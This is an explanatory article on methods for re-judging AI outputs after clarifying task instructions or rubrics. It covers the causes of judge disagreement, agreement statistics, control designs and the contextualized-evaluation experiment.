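# Re-judging AI outputs after clarifying the task instructions or rubric

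## Why judges of AI outputs disagree

People and models that grade AI outputs often disagree, and it is rarely obvious whether the judges or their instructions are at fault. To find out, a researcher can clarify the instructions, have the same outputs re-judged, and check how much of the disagreement remains.

*Contextualized Evaluations* (Malaviya, Chang et al., 2024) discusses the request "Is coffee good for you?" One answer lists benefits such as antioxidants and mental alertness. Suppose a second answer spends most of its length on caffeine and blood pressure. A judge who pictures a healthy adult will probably prefer the first answer and find the second alarmist. A judge who pictures someone with hypertension will prefer the second. Neither has misread anything; they disagree because the request leaves out the user's health and each judge assumes something different about it.

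A judge is a person or model that rates AI outputs, compares them, or marks them pass or fail. Intent is what the user wanted, including facts that the request leaves out (here, the hypertension). A rubric is the written criteria for judging an output. Guidelines are the full instructions for people who label data, made up of the rubric, examples, and rules for hard cases.

Requests like the coffee one are common in the data researchers use to compare models. Malaviya and colleagues took 3,580 queries from five benchmark datasets and had GPT-4o label them, allowing more than one label per query. About 76% were open-ended, 19% subjective and 18% incomplete. Phrases with two meanings, as in "What is a transformer?", were much rarer than missing information, appearing in under 2% of queries.

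Developers use judgments of this kind in several parts of AI development, including reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way of training chatbots. In RLHF, people compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and developers tune the language model to earn high rewards (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, 2026). Disagreement tends to be lost because developers commonly train the reward model on the majority verdict. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that standard reward models favor one response about as decisively on pairs where people disagreed as on pairs where they agreed.

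Benchmarks and leaderboards also rank models by verdicts, and the judge is often another language model. Judgments also matter in experiments on whether people can oversee models more capable than themselves. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) summarizes the "sandwiching" design, in which a non-expert who cannot do or check a task alone supervises a model with the help of an oversight technique. Researchers then compare the result with what expert supervision achieves. *Confirmation bias* (2025) covers a related problem, in which human judges see the output of a system that is right most of the time. Such experiments set out to count wrong verdicts, so a judge who only understood the question differently makes the count inaccurate.

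### Four sources of disagreement

Instructions are ambiguous when they allow more than one reasonable reading and the readings lead to different verdicts. The coffee request is ambiguous about the user. Rubrics can be ambiguous too. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that "helpful" may mean informative to one judge, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third. Experts can also disagree for this reason. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), three trained examiners and 26 model judges graded the same 15 essay answers from the Thai bar exam. Where the regulations left a point of interpretation open, the examiners split two to one between coherent readings. None of the 26 models reproduced the minority reading, so an all-model panel would have given little sign that the rubric had a gap.

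Judge error is a verdict that is wrong under the reading the judge should have used, or under the one the judge did use. In a likely example from *Diverging Preferences*, a user asks about an algorithm for finding a generator of a multiplicative group, and one response recommends the Sieve of Eratosthenes, which finds prime numbers. A judge who prefers that response has missed a mistake, not read "helpful" in an unusual way. Errors can also be procedural. According to *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026), human labelers given long written definitions fell back on intuition and treated a task that allowed several labels as if it allowed only one.

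Judges can also understand the request and the criteria but want different things. For *CoVal* (2026), Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues at OpenAI recruited about 1,000 people from 19 countries, who ranked chatbot responses and rated or wrote criteria for a good one. One prompt asked whether a universal basic income would help the US economy. Among the criteria that drew positive ratings, one asks for arguments on both sides so that users can reach their own conclusion, and another asks for a clear, one-sided stance "rather than presenting a purely balanced summary". Rewording the prompt would not make these two criteria compatible. If a rule favored balance, judges who followed it would agree, but their values would not change.

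Retest variation is disagreement between a judge's own verdicts when the instructions have not changed. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons three days later without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response in 68.0% of the comparisons, with a rate of 73.9% where the original preference had been strong and 58.6% where it had been slight. Almost a third of the preferences failed to hold even though the participants were judging answers to their own past queries and did not have to guess the user's intent.

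Model judges can also give different verdicts when they repeat a judgment. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, asked two small OpenAI models to compare the same two closely matched answers 50 times for each of 29 questions. On average, 13.6% of verdicts differed from the judge's own majority verdict. (The order of the two answers varied between trials, so part of this may be a preference for whichever answer came first.) *Rating Roulette* (2025) reports that on MT-Bench, a set of conversational test questions, the most consistent of three model judges gave the same judgment on all three runs in only 61.3% of cases. Researchers seldom check whether people repeat their own judgments. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) cites a count of 56 papers that report test-retest reliability, out of more than 80,000 in the main archive of computational linguistics. Any re-judging study needs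 a control in which judges repeat the task with unchanged instructions, since some verdicts will change anyway.

These four sources are hard to tell apart in data. For example, test-retest checks will not expose ambiguity because, as Ghafouri and colleagues note, a judge who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" is consistent. An unstable judge may also be switching between two readings of a vague rule.

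The border between ambiguity and values is the most slippery. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues studied two datasets in which several people had compared each pair of responses, and found that 39% of pairs in one and 24% in the other showed real divergence. They then sorted disputed pairs by cause, allowing several causes per pair:

| Cause of the dispute | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
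|---|---|---|
| Length of the response | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Underspecified task | 20% | 22% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

The last row counts flawed responses, not judge errors, since two judges may both see a flaw and weigh it differently. The authors conclude that most disagreement comes from individual taste rather than mistakes, which seems right for judges who report their own preferences. But length and format are also on Malaviya and colleagues' list of things a request may leave out. If the judge is supposed to decide on behalf of a particular user who wanted two sentences, a disagreement about length has a correct answer. Whether a disagreement counts as taste or ambiguity therefore depends partly on whose preference the judge was supposed to report.

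### The inference behind re-judging

The right remedy depends on why judges disagree. When they interpret the criteria differently, Ghafouri and colleagues would fix the instrument, such as the instructions or rubric. When their values differ, they would keep the disagreement and perhaps personalize the model, and they would exclude or downweight answers that don't reflect a stable preference. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, recommend running a small pilot before any large labeling effort, then asking whether further clarification could settle the disagreements it reveals or whether the task truly depends on personal judgment.

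Re-judging after clarifying the instructions tests whether unclear instructions caused the disagreement. If they did, clear instructions should remove it. Any residual disagreement is then evidence about the other three sources. *Improving Labeling Consistency* reports that detailed written definitions cut disagreement among model judges by a factor of up to 57. It uses the remaining disputes to diagnose what went wrong, and traces most of them to cases where more than one provision applied.

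When disagreement falls after a clarification, the old wording may have been ambiguous, or the new wording may have pushed judges toward one side of a dispute about values. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes revisions to the company's Model Spec, the published document on how its models should behave. It separates changes of principle from "clarifications", where the existing principles already supported what people wanted but the wording left room for interpretation. Both kinds of edit can raise agreement, but only clarifications do so by removing an ambiguity.

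### Measuring agreement

Percentage agreement is the share of items on which two judges give the same verdict. With three or more judges, there are two ways to compute it. Suppose two of three judges prefer answer A. Malaviya and colleagues count the share of verdicts that match the majority, which is 67%. The usual method is to count the share of pairs of judges who agree, which is 33% because only one of the three pairs agrees. Readers need to know which method each study used before comparing percentages across studies.

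The larger problem is that judges can often agree by chance. In an example from Artstein and Poesio's *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* (2008), two coders who each put 95% of items in one category would agree on 90.5% of items by chance alone. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) describes the same problem with model judges that label nearly everything "safe" and so reach high raw agreement without meaningful reliability.

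Cohen's kappa corrects for this. Write Ao for the observed agreement and Ae for the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (Ao − Ae) / (1 − Ae)

A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Here is an example from Artstein and Poesio, recast as two judges who pass or fail 100 answers:

| | Judge A passes | Judge A fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge B passes | 20 | 20 | 40 |
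| Judge B fails | 10 | 50 | 60 |
| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

The judges agree on 20 + 50 answers, so Ao = 0.70. Judge A passes 30% and judge B 40%, so by chance both would pass 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12 of the answers and both would fail 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42, which makes Ae = 0.54. Kappa is then 0.16 / 0.46, or about 0.35, which means that 70% agreement is roughly a third of the way from chance agreement to perfect agreement.

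Cohen's kappa is for two judges. Fleiss' kappa allows more, using agreement between pairs of judges and a chance level calculated from everyone's pooled verdicts. Krippendorff's alpha equals 1 − Do/De, where Do is the observed disagreement and De is the disagreement expected by chance. It is more flexible because the researcher chooses how much weight to give each kind of disagreement. On a five-point scale, for example, a 1 against a 5 can count for much more than a 4 against a 5. It also works with missing verdicts, which is useful when no judge has seen every item.

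All of these coefficients describe a whole set of items. To find out which single items or rules divide a panel, researchers can use the entropy of its verdicts:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

where p is the share of judges giving each verdict. Five judges who all agree have an entropy of 0 bits. A 4–1 split gives 0.72 and a 3–2 split 0.97. He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025), in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, used entropy to compare 56 rules adapted from Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models. Five model judges decided whether real chatbot conversations complied with each rule. For 20 of the rules, at least one judge dissented in more than half of the conversations. Entropy has no correction for chance, however, and a split panel looks the same whether the cause is a vague rule or a careless judge.

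No agreement statistic measures correctness. Two witnesses, as Artstein and Poesio remark, may share the same prejudice and both be wrong.

### Three judges and one specification

Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models* (a different team from that of *Diverging Preferences*), show how much capable judges can disagree even when given the same long document. They generated requests that force a trade-off between two values and collected responses from five OpenAI models. Three leading models of the time, Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, each received the complete OpenAI Model Spec and judged whether a response was compliant, non-compliant or ambiguous. A verdict of non-compliant or ambiguous counts as a flag.

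Of 5,000 responses, Claude flagged 48.1%, o3 flagged 35.5% and Gemini flagged 36.5%. Claude and o3 agreed 67.52% of the time, Claude and Gemini 72.39%, and o3 and Gemini 76.84%. Fleiss' kappa was 0.42, which is consistent with these figures. Mean pairwise agreement is 72.25%, and the pooled flag rate of 40% gives chance agreement of about 52%, so kappa is (0.7225 − 0.52) / 0.48 ≈ 0.42.

Claude being the strictest judge would not fully explain the disagreement. Claude and o3 disagreed on about 32.5% of responses, but their flag rates differ by only 12.6 points. So Claude must have flagged a response that o3 passed in about 22.5% of cases, and o3 must have flagged one that Claude passed in about 10%. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues also observe that no judge was consistently strict or lenient.

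They attribute most of the disagreement to different interpretations of the specification "rather than oversight or error", and give three examples. In one, a parent asks for a homeschool science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and the response supplies it. o3 judged the response compliant because the curriculum contained no falsehoods. Claude flagged it, arguing that leaving out established science sacrifices factual accuracy. This looks like a gap in the specification, which could say whether omission counts as inaccuracy. In another example, a user asks for a great-grandmother's account of surviving the Holocaust to be retold in Gen-Z slang, and the response declines. Gemini accepted the refusal as the polite pushback that the specification permits, but Claude held that users may have their own material transformed.

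The remaining case is less clear. A response explained loan underwriting with a simplified example. Claude passed it as educational, but o3 flagged it for lacking a disclaimer, citing a section on regulated advice. Claude's printed reasoning doesn't mention that section. Claude may have read the section as not applying to an educational example, or may have overlooked it, which would be judge error.

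The paper's explanation is also plausible because OpenAI itself calls the Model Spec "inherently underspecified" and expects rankings under it to depend on which model interprets it. But three worked cases cannot show how much of the disagreement comes from interpretation, and a kappa from one set of verdicts cannot separate differing readings of the text from variation between repeated runs. Re-judging could separate them. The test would add one sentence each on omission, disclaimers and transforming a user's own material, give the amended document and the same responses to the same three judges, and compare the change in kappa with the change from a second run on the original text.

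## How to design a re-judging study

Like the test proposed above for the three judges of the Model Spec, any re-judging study collects two rounds of verdicts on the same outputs, with a clarification in between. Disagreement often falls in the second round even if the clarification had no effect, so most of the design work goes into estimating how much it would have fallen without the clarification.

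### The basic steps

Results from a random sample of outputs apply to the judges' ordinary work. Researchers on a small budget may prefer to use only the outputs on which judges disagreed, since a clarification could resolve those disagreements, but such a sample is no longer typical. In *Beyond Majority Vote* (2026), which concerns errors in medical text, first-pass annotators labeled most sections error-free, while the medical experts and fact checkers who settled doubtful cases mostly found errors. These adjudicators saw only sections where something had already pointed to an error, so the fact that they found errors more often doesn't mean they were stricter.

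For the first verdicts, at least two judges should rate each output without seeing each other's answers. The researcher should keep every individual verdict, because a stored majority vote doesn't show who dissented. A model judge may also change between rounds, since some vendors' model names are aliases that can later point to a new version. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) checked for this by having twelve model judges score the same 12 essays at the start of data collection, at the day boundary and at the end. A jump in those scores would have revealed a changed model.

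The clarification should give any vague wording one specific meaning. It helps to write down in advance which verdicts should change, and in which direction. In the example of the homeschool curriculum without evolution, a new sentence stating that omission counts as inaccuracy should change some verdicts on one-sided curricula from pass to fail, but leave the verdict on the loan-underwriting answer unchanged. If verdicts on loan answers also change, either the new sentence had an unintended effect or the verdicts were already unstable.

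Judges then apply the clarified instructions or rubric to the old outputs, and the researcher compares the two rounds using the same items, the same number of judges per item and the same measure of agreement. It is best to choose the measure, and the size of change that will count as an effect, before anyone sees the second-round verdicts.

### Disagreements that vanish by themselves

Suppose two judges each pass or fail 1,000 outputs. Of these, 400 are ambiguous, and the judges disagree on half of them. The other 600 are clear, but each judge errs on 5% of them. The judges disagree on a clear output when exactly one of them errs, which happens 2 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 9.5% of the time. Round one therefore yields 200 disagreements on ambiguous outputs and 57 on clear ones, for a total of 257.

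The researcher now sends only the 257 disputed outputs to a new pair of judges from the same pool, with the same instructions. These judges disagree on half of the 200 ambiguous outputs and 9.5% of the 57 clear ones, or about 105 in total. The number of disagreements has fallen by 59% without any clarification.

Statisticians call this regression to the mean. An output is disputed partly because it is hard to judge and partly by bad luck, and the bad luck mostly doesn't repeat. *The need to control for regression to the mean in social psychology* gives a medical example. People tend to seek treatment when their symptoms are at their worst, so they usually improve afterwards even if the treatment is useless. A placebo group improves for the same reason, which is why trials compare treated patients with that group rather than with their own earlier state.

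Now suppose the clarification works, and makes half of the ambiguous outputs clear:

| Disputed in round one | Number | Still disputed, old instructions | Still disputed, clarified instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous, and the clarification doesn't help | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| Ambiguous, and the clarification makes them clear | 100 | 50 | 9.5 |
| Clear from the start | 57 | 5.4 | 5.4 |
| Total | 257 | about 105 | about 65 |

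The clarification itself settled about 40 disputes over these outputs (105 − 65). A plain before-and-after comparison would overstate its effect as 192 (257 − 65).

Re-judging all 1,000 outputs avoids this problem. The expected number of disagreements is again 257 with unchanged instructions and 176 with the clarification, an effect of 81. This is twice the effect for the disputed outputs alone because the first two judges also agreed by luck on 200 ambiguous outputs, and the clarification makes half of those clear as well. Re-judging only the disputed outputs can still be sensible, provided a control group re-judges them too, because it takes a quarter of the work and the relative precision is only slightly worse. If the outputs are independent, the 95% confidence interval is about 20 to 61 for the estimate of 40 from the disputed outputs, and about 45 to 117 for the estimate of 81 from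 all outputs.

The 59% in the example assumes new judges drawn at random, because it treats each reading of an ambiguous output as a fresh coin toss. If the original two judges came back and read each ambiguous output the same way as before, all 200 ambiguous disputes would return. About 205 of the 257 disputes would then remain, and only 20% would vanish. A researcher therefore can't use a retest rate measured on a different group of judges. *Assessing regression to the mean effects in health care initiatives* suggests, as a fallback for programs without a control group, looking at how extreme cases changed in periods when nobody intervened. The equivalent here would be to compare two earlier rounds of labels collected under the same guidelines.

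Re-judging only the disputes also leaves every agreed verdict unexamined, including those where both judges were wrong. The same problem arises when evaluating medical tests. *Clinical Performance of a Fully Integrated Sample-to-Answer Multiplex PCR Respiratory Panel* compared a new test with an established one and found 86 conflicting results. A third test agreed with the new one in 55 of them and with the established one in 31. The investigators still did not reclassify any results, because they had run the third test only on the conflicts and it had its own quirks.

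### The clarification effect and its controls

The quantity of interest is the difference between two second rounds:

clarification effect = D(retest) − D(clarified)

D(retest) is the share of outputs on which judges disagree when they re-judge under unchanged instructions, and D(clarified) is the share on which comparable judges disagree after the clarification. In the example, these are 41% and 25% of the 257 disputed outputs, so the effect is about 16 percentage points. The formula does not use the disagreement from round one.

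Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) make the same kind of subtraction for single judges in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* They measure how often a model's verdicts change when they edit the policy it applies, then subtract jitter, which is how often the verdicts change when they rerun the identical prompt. Jitter was 0.7% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 6.8% for GPT-5.4-mini. If 7% of each model's verdicts changed after an edit, the edit would explain nearly all of the changes for Haiku and almost none for GPT-5.4-mini.

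Re-judging under the old text controls for chance but not for the effect of receiving a new text. People who are told their rubric has changed may read it more carefully than people who receive the familiar version, and so become more consistent even if the changes clarify nothing. To control for this, the researcher can give a third group a placebo edit, which is a revision of about the same length that is announced in the same way but adds nothing new. Disagreement in the placebo group then replaces D(retest) in the formula, and the difference between the placebo group and the unchanged group measures the effect of receiving any revision.

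The hard part of writing a placebo edit is changing the wording without changing the meaning. Weng and colleagues had three annotators confirm that each reworded policy kept its meaning. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, used a different comparison, in which an editor model clarified randomly chosen clauses of a rubric as well as the disputed ones. This tests whether the choice of clauses matters, while a placebo edit tests whether the content of the revision matters at all.

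The remaining control is to set some items aside before drafting the clarification and measure its effect only on them. People who write clarifications usually have disputed outputs at hand and often copy a few into the guidelines as examples. Judges will then agree on those outputs because the guidelines contain the answer, which is little evidence that they will agree on new ones. Han and Kim used 20% of their material to find and rewrite disputed clauses and the other 80% for evaluation. They split it by article or conversation, so that no source text appeared in both parts. If they had split it by summary, a clause based on one summary of a news story could have helped judges with another summary of the same story.

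This grouping also affects the statistics, because sixteen summaries of one article are not independent pieces of evidence. Han and Kim therefore used a cluster bootstrap. This method draws whole articles at random, with replacement, recalculates the difference between conditions, and repeats the process 10,000 times to see how much the difference varies. They also decided beforehand to count a change in Krippendorff's alpha only if it reached 0.05 and its interval excluded zero.

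### The same judges or new ones

Some judges are stricter than others, so bringing the original judges back keeps strictness much the same in both rounds. But the judges will have changed in other ways between rounds.

Judges may remember their first verdicts. *Consistency is Key* (Abercrombie et al., 2023) found 56 computational linguistics papers with retests. Fifteen did not give enough information to work out how long annotators waited, and most of the others had them repeat items within the same session. Two compared several intervals, one from a week to a month and the other from minutes to days. In both, people became less consistent as the gap grew, so a short gap makes judges look more consistent than they are.

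Memory can also exaggerate the effect of a clarification. Judges who get the old instructions again may repeat the verdicts they remember, which preserves their accidental disagreements, while judges who get a new rubric have a reason to reconsider, which removes accidental disagreements as well as those caused by ambiguity. A placebo edit helps by giving the control group the same reason to reconsider. Anchoring has the opposite effect, because a judge who has already argued for a verdict may interpret the new rule to fit it, making a good clarification look less effective than it is.

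Practice changes verdicts too. Markiewicz, Bajcar and colleagues (2026), in *How Annotation Trains Annotators*, had 25 people, among them psychologists, teachers, parents and adolescents, look for 20 techniques of social influence in AI-generated dialogues. Each person labeled 30 texts, then about 174 others over two weeks, then the original 30 again from scratch. They became faster, from 6.56 to 5.86 minutes per text, and more certain of their answers. On average only 65% of the labels for a technique survived. The changes were partly systematic: the vague technique "liking" lost a quarter of its labels, while the more specific "labeling" gained 46%. Yet agreement between annotators barely moved, from an alpha of 0.319 to 0.327. A before-and-after study of a new guideline could easily have taken this drift for the guideline's work. (It was not a perfectly clean retest either, because the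 researchers held a session after the first round to answer questions, though without discussing any particular text.)

Returning judges who receive a revised rubric and a set of disputed outputs may guess that the researcher hopes for more agreement, and may start choosing the verdict they expect others to give. Mixing in outputs that nobody disputed, without marking which are which, makes the aim harder to guess.

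The alternative is to recruit new judges and assign them at random to the old or the new instructions. Each judge sees an output only once, so memory, anchoring and practice on those outputs can't affect the results. This design needs more judges, because strictness now varies between the groups and only larger groups will even out the difference.

Random assignment matters most when panels are small. *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* (2026) reports exact agreement of 62% among three experienced annotators in one round and 39% in the next, when a newcomer replaced one of them. The newcomer saw stigma in 66.7% of items, the other two in 30.0% and 24.7%. If a revised guideline had been introduced at the same time, the drop in agreement would have been wrongly attributed to the revision.

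*Annotating for Hate Speech* (2020) compared two groups of annotators, 24 people in total. One group marked online comments as hate speech or not, using the definition in the Maltese Criminal Code. The other answered separate questions about whether a comment was negative, whom it targeted and whether it contained a threat or a suggestion. Agreement (Fleiss' kappa) was 0.54 in the yes-or-no group and 0.69 in the other. To compare the groups, the researchers had to convert the detailed answers into yes or no with a rule of their own. Some of the higher agreement may come from applying that same rule to everyone's answers, since each annotator in the yes-or-no group had to make the final decision alone.

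Clinical researchers often use a crossover design, in which every patient receives both treatments with a "washout" period in between. *Considerations for Issues of Regression to the Mean and Contextual Effects* notes that this design fails when a treatment has lasting effects. Clarifications have lasting effects, because a judge who has learned that omission counts as inaccuracy can't unlearn it. A workable compromise is to have all judges do the first round under the old text, then randomly assign half of them to the new text for the second. Both groups then start round two with the same memories and practice. The researcher can also group judges by how strict they were in round one and randomize within each group (stratified randomization), so that chance doesn't put most of the strict judges on one side.

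Nothing carries over when a model judge starts a new session, so the researcher can run every judge under every version of the instructions, in any order. The researcher only needs to turn off response caching, which would return a stored answer and make the judge look perfectly stable.

### How much verdicts change on retest

Abercrombie and colleagues also ran their own retest. They took 50 items from each of four datasets and asked crowdworkers to label them twice, two weeks apart, with the original instructions. Sixteen people finished all rounds.

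| Task | Agreement between two people | Agreement of one person with their own earlier label |
|---|---|---|
| Is this text offensive? | 68.3% | 74.4% |
| Is its sentiment positive, negative or neither? | 63.6% | 69.2% |
| Does one sentence follow from another? | 58.6% | 72.6% |
| Does this expression refer to something? | 76.2% | 80.5% |
| Overall | 66.7% | 74.2% |

People thus contradicted themselves on about 26% of items and each other on about 33%. If they had differed only through random wavering, the two rates would be equal. Lasting differences between people therefore explain roughly 7 of the 33 percentage points, and wavering could account for the rest. The items were unusually hard because the researchers had picked ones that the original annotators disagreed about, so both rates are too high for everyday labeling but about right for a study that re-judges disputes.

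In the same paper, these two rates alone did not pick out the ambiguous items, which is a good reason to change the instructions and see how the judgments change. The paper tested the theory that items are subjective if they divide people who are each consistent, and ambiguous or difficult if people also contradict themselves. Two postdoctoral researchers sorted the items into ambiguous, subjective and straightforward. Their labels had no significant relation to the agreement rates, and they agreed little with each other, with scores between 0.02 and 0.47 depending on the task.

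Even experts can disagree with their own earlier judgments. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026), one expert divided three Sumerian myths into segments and gave each segment one of seven functions, such as "disruption" or "negotiation", then repeated the task at intervals of five weeks to ten months. Kappa between runs was 0.47 to 0.73 for where the segments began, but only 0.17 to 0.29 for their labels, even though the expert had invented the labels. One person's analysis of myths is weak evidence about how people judge AI outputs, but the gap suggests measuring retest variation on the exact verdict the study will use. A judge may reliably notice that a passage is faulty but classify the fault differently each time.

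Model judges range from almost perfectly stable to about as unstable as people. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) had four judges make the same comparisons ten times. Each judge's version was fixed, and its temperature, which controls random word choice, was set to zero, which should make a model repeat itself. On Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult user requests, Gemini 2.5 Pro flipped 4.9% of its verdicts. Among comparisons where its verdict ever changed, the flip rate was about 40%, which implies that roughly one comparison in eight produced all of the instability. Claude Haiku 4.5 flipped only 0.13%, and the least stable judge flipped 9.7%. Because flips cluster on close calls, an average over a whole benchmark will badly understate the retest variation in a sample of disputed outputs.

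The judge's settings matter as much as the choice of model. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, report a mean retest alpha of 0.943 across 16 judges on MT-Bench. *Rating Roulette* reports alphas between 0.265 and 0.563 for three other judges on the same benchmark. Norman and colleagues set the temperature to zero and switched off the models' reasoning, while the judges in *Rating Roulette* sampled their answers. The models also differed, so the settings probably don't explain the whole gap.

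Setting the temperature to zero makes verdicts more consistent but no better. In *Rating Roulette*, Qwen 3 checked summaries for factual consistency and reached 79.4% balanced accuracy on a single run, 79.2% with sampling turned off, and 80.6% by majority vote over three sampled runs. The most stable judge that Norman and colleagues tested, Qwen 3 8B, had a retest alpha of 0.992 but was also the most biased toward answers in one position, so it consistently repeated the same mistake. Running each judge several times and swapping the order of the answers takes more compute, but reduces noise and bias in both arms of the comparison.

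A clarification can also change how much a judge's scores vary between repeated runs. Han and Kim had five judges score some news summaries three times under the original rubric and three times under the clarified one. GPT-6 Luna's scores differed in 24.6% of pairs of runs before the clarification and 21.4% after. For Claude Opus 5.5, the rate rose from 8.6% to 11.3%. Researchers should therefore repeat the judging under both sets of instructions.

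### When kappa falls and agreement does not

A clarification often moves the standard as well as making it clearer. If a rubric now says that only serious errors should fail an answer, more answers will pass. This changes kappa even if the judges agree exactly as often as before, because chance agreement depends on how verdicts split between pass and fail. Suppose two judges rate 100 answers:

| | Verdicts split 50/50 | Verdicts split 90/10 |
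|---|---|---|
| Both pass | 45 | 85 |
| Both fail | 45 | 5 |
| Judges disagree | 10 | 10 |
| Agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 50% | 82% |
| Kappa | 0.80 | 0.44 |

With an even split, chance agreement is 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.50, and kappa is 0.40 / 0.50 = 0.80. With the lenient standard, chance agreement rises to 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, and kappa falls to 0.08 / 0.18 = 0.44. A researcher who reported only kappa would conclude that the clarification had done harm.

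The lower kappa shows that the judges agree poorly on which answers deserve to fail. Under the lenient standard, 15 answers got a fail from at least one judge, but only five got a fail from both. This doesn't show that the new rubric confused the judges. *Tackling Hate Speech in Low-resource Languages with Context Experts* (2023) describes the extreme case, in which one annotator finds a single hateful post among 100 and the other finds none. They agree on 99 posts, but kappa is zero.

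The pass rate can shift substantially. When Weng and colleagues replaced a strict safety policy with a lenient one covering the same risks, 32% to 71% of verdicts changed, depending on the judge, and all but one of the changes were from unsafe to safe.

Replacing kappa with AC1, which the study of mental health stigma reports, doesn't solve the problem. AC1 estimates chance agreement as 2p(1 − p), where p is the overall pass rate. For the table above, AC1 is 0.80 with the even split and 0.88 with the lenient standard, so it rises where kappa falls. A re-judging study should report the plain rate of disagreement and each judge's pass rate under both sets of instructions, along with kappa or AC1.

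The percentage and the coefficient must also be calculated from the same items. Norman and colleagues warn that 85% agreement on MT-Bench corresponds to a kappa of only about 0.48, and they attribute the gap to chance agreement of about one third. But with chance agreement of one third, 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.78. The rest of the gap probably arises because their kappa includes comparisons that people called a tie, while their percentage excludes them. If a clarification changes how often judges declare a tie, a percentage that excludes ties will cover different outputs before and after the clarification.

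## Telling judges what the user wanted

If judges disagree because a request leaves something out, the most direct clarification is to tell them what the user wanted. Malaviya and colleagues first tested this in 2024 and called the method "contextualized evaluation". Their requests came from existing benchmarks, and they couldn't ask the users what they had wanted, so they had language models make up a plausible context for each request.

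### How the experiment worked

A context is a list of follow-up questions with answers. For a request for a five-day itinerary in Switzerland, the questions cover the traveler's budget (economy, mid-range or luxury), favorite activities and travel companions. Each question had to be one whose answer could change the response, and its possible answers had to be realistic, varied and reasonably complete.

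GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro all judged that 1,881 of the 3,580 benchmark queries needed context. For each of these, the researchers randomly chose one model's questions and kept those that all three models considered important, about nine per query. GPT-4o then picked one answer to each question so that the answers fit together. 251 people reviewed the questions for 154 queries. By majority vote, they rated about 76% of the questions important, and 90% of the answer sets realistic, 80% diverse and 75% complete.

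The experiment had three settings:

| Setting | Did the responding models see the context? | Did the judges see it? |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | No | No |
| Judges only | No | Yes |
| Both | Yes | Yes |

The standard and judges-only settings use the same responses, so comparing them shows how the context affected the judging. The last setting uses different responses.

The judges compared responses from three pairs of models: GPT-4o with Gemini 1.5 Flash, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Llama 3.1 405B, and Gemma 2 27B with Jamba 1.5 Large. They could prefer either response or call a tie. Three people judged each of 100 queries for every pair in every setting, which makes 2,700 human ratings. The researchers assigned people to settings at random and let each person judge at most three examples, so memory and practice could have had only a little effect. Panels of five model judges, none of them from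 the pair being compared, did the same task for the full set of queries.

### Results when only the judges saw the context

Agreement rose for every pair:

| Models compared | People, no context | People, with context | Model judges, no context | Model judges, with context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 70.67% | 75.00% | 68.03% | 78.34% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B | 65.99% | 71.33% | 64.00% | 74.57% |
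| Gemma 2 27B and Jamba 1.5 Large | 71.33% | 74.00% | 73.22% | 80.98% |

When only the judges saw the context, none of the human increases was statistically significant. The model judges gained 8 to 11 points, and all three of their increases were significant. When the responding models also saw the context, human agreement on Claude and Llama reached 74.67%, the only significant human increase in the study, but people were judging new responses in that setting.

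When the responses stayed the same, adding context changed which model won among model judges but not among people. GPT-4o's win rate against Gemini rose from 39.07% to 53.69% among model judges, which put it ahead, but only from 40.24% to 40.86% among people, who still preferred Gemini. The model judges also reversed their order on the other two pairs, while people reversed neither. People did prefer GPT-4o to Gemini, by 52.75% to 32.97%, when both models had used the context to write their responses. This suggests that GPT-4o adapted better to the user, not that the earlier judges had misunderstood the request.

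The model judges therefore agreed more with one another but no more with people. The human and model panels favored the same model in two of the three pairs without context, but in only one with it.

### What the agreement figures mean

Agreement here is the share of verdicts that match the panel's majority, and it is high even when judges guess. If three judges choose at random between two equally likely options, they are unanimous a quarter of the time (100% agreement) and otherwise split two to one (67%), for an average of 75%. If a tie is a third equally likely option, they are unanimous one time in nine, split two to one six times in nine, and all differ two times in nine. When all three differ, the largest group is a single judge, so agreement counts as 33%, and the overall average is 63%.

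People in the experiment had three options but probably called ties less often than they picked a winner, so their chance level is between 63% and 75%. Every human figure in the table falls in that range. The rise from 71% to 75% agreement is small, and the initial 71% was much closer to chance than it sounds.

The published win rates leave out queries without a majority, which makes it possible to work out how the human panels split. Over the 300 comparisons in each setting:

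| How the three people voted | No context | With context |
|---|---|---|
| All the same | 77 | 93 |
| Two against one | 170 | 175 |
| All different | 53 | 32 |

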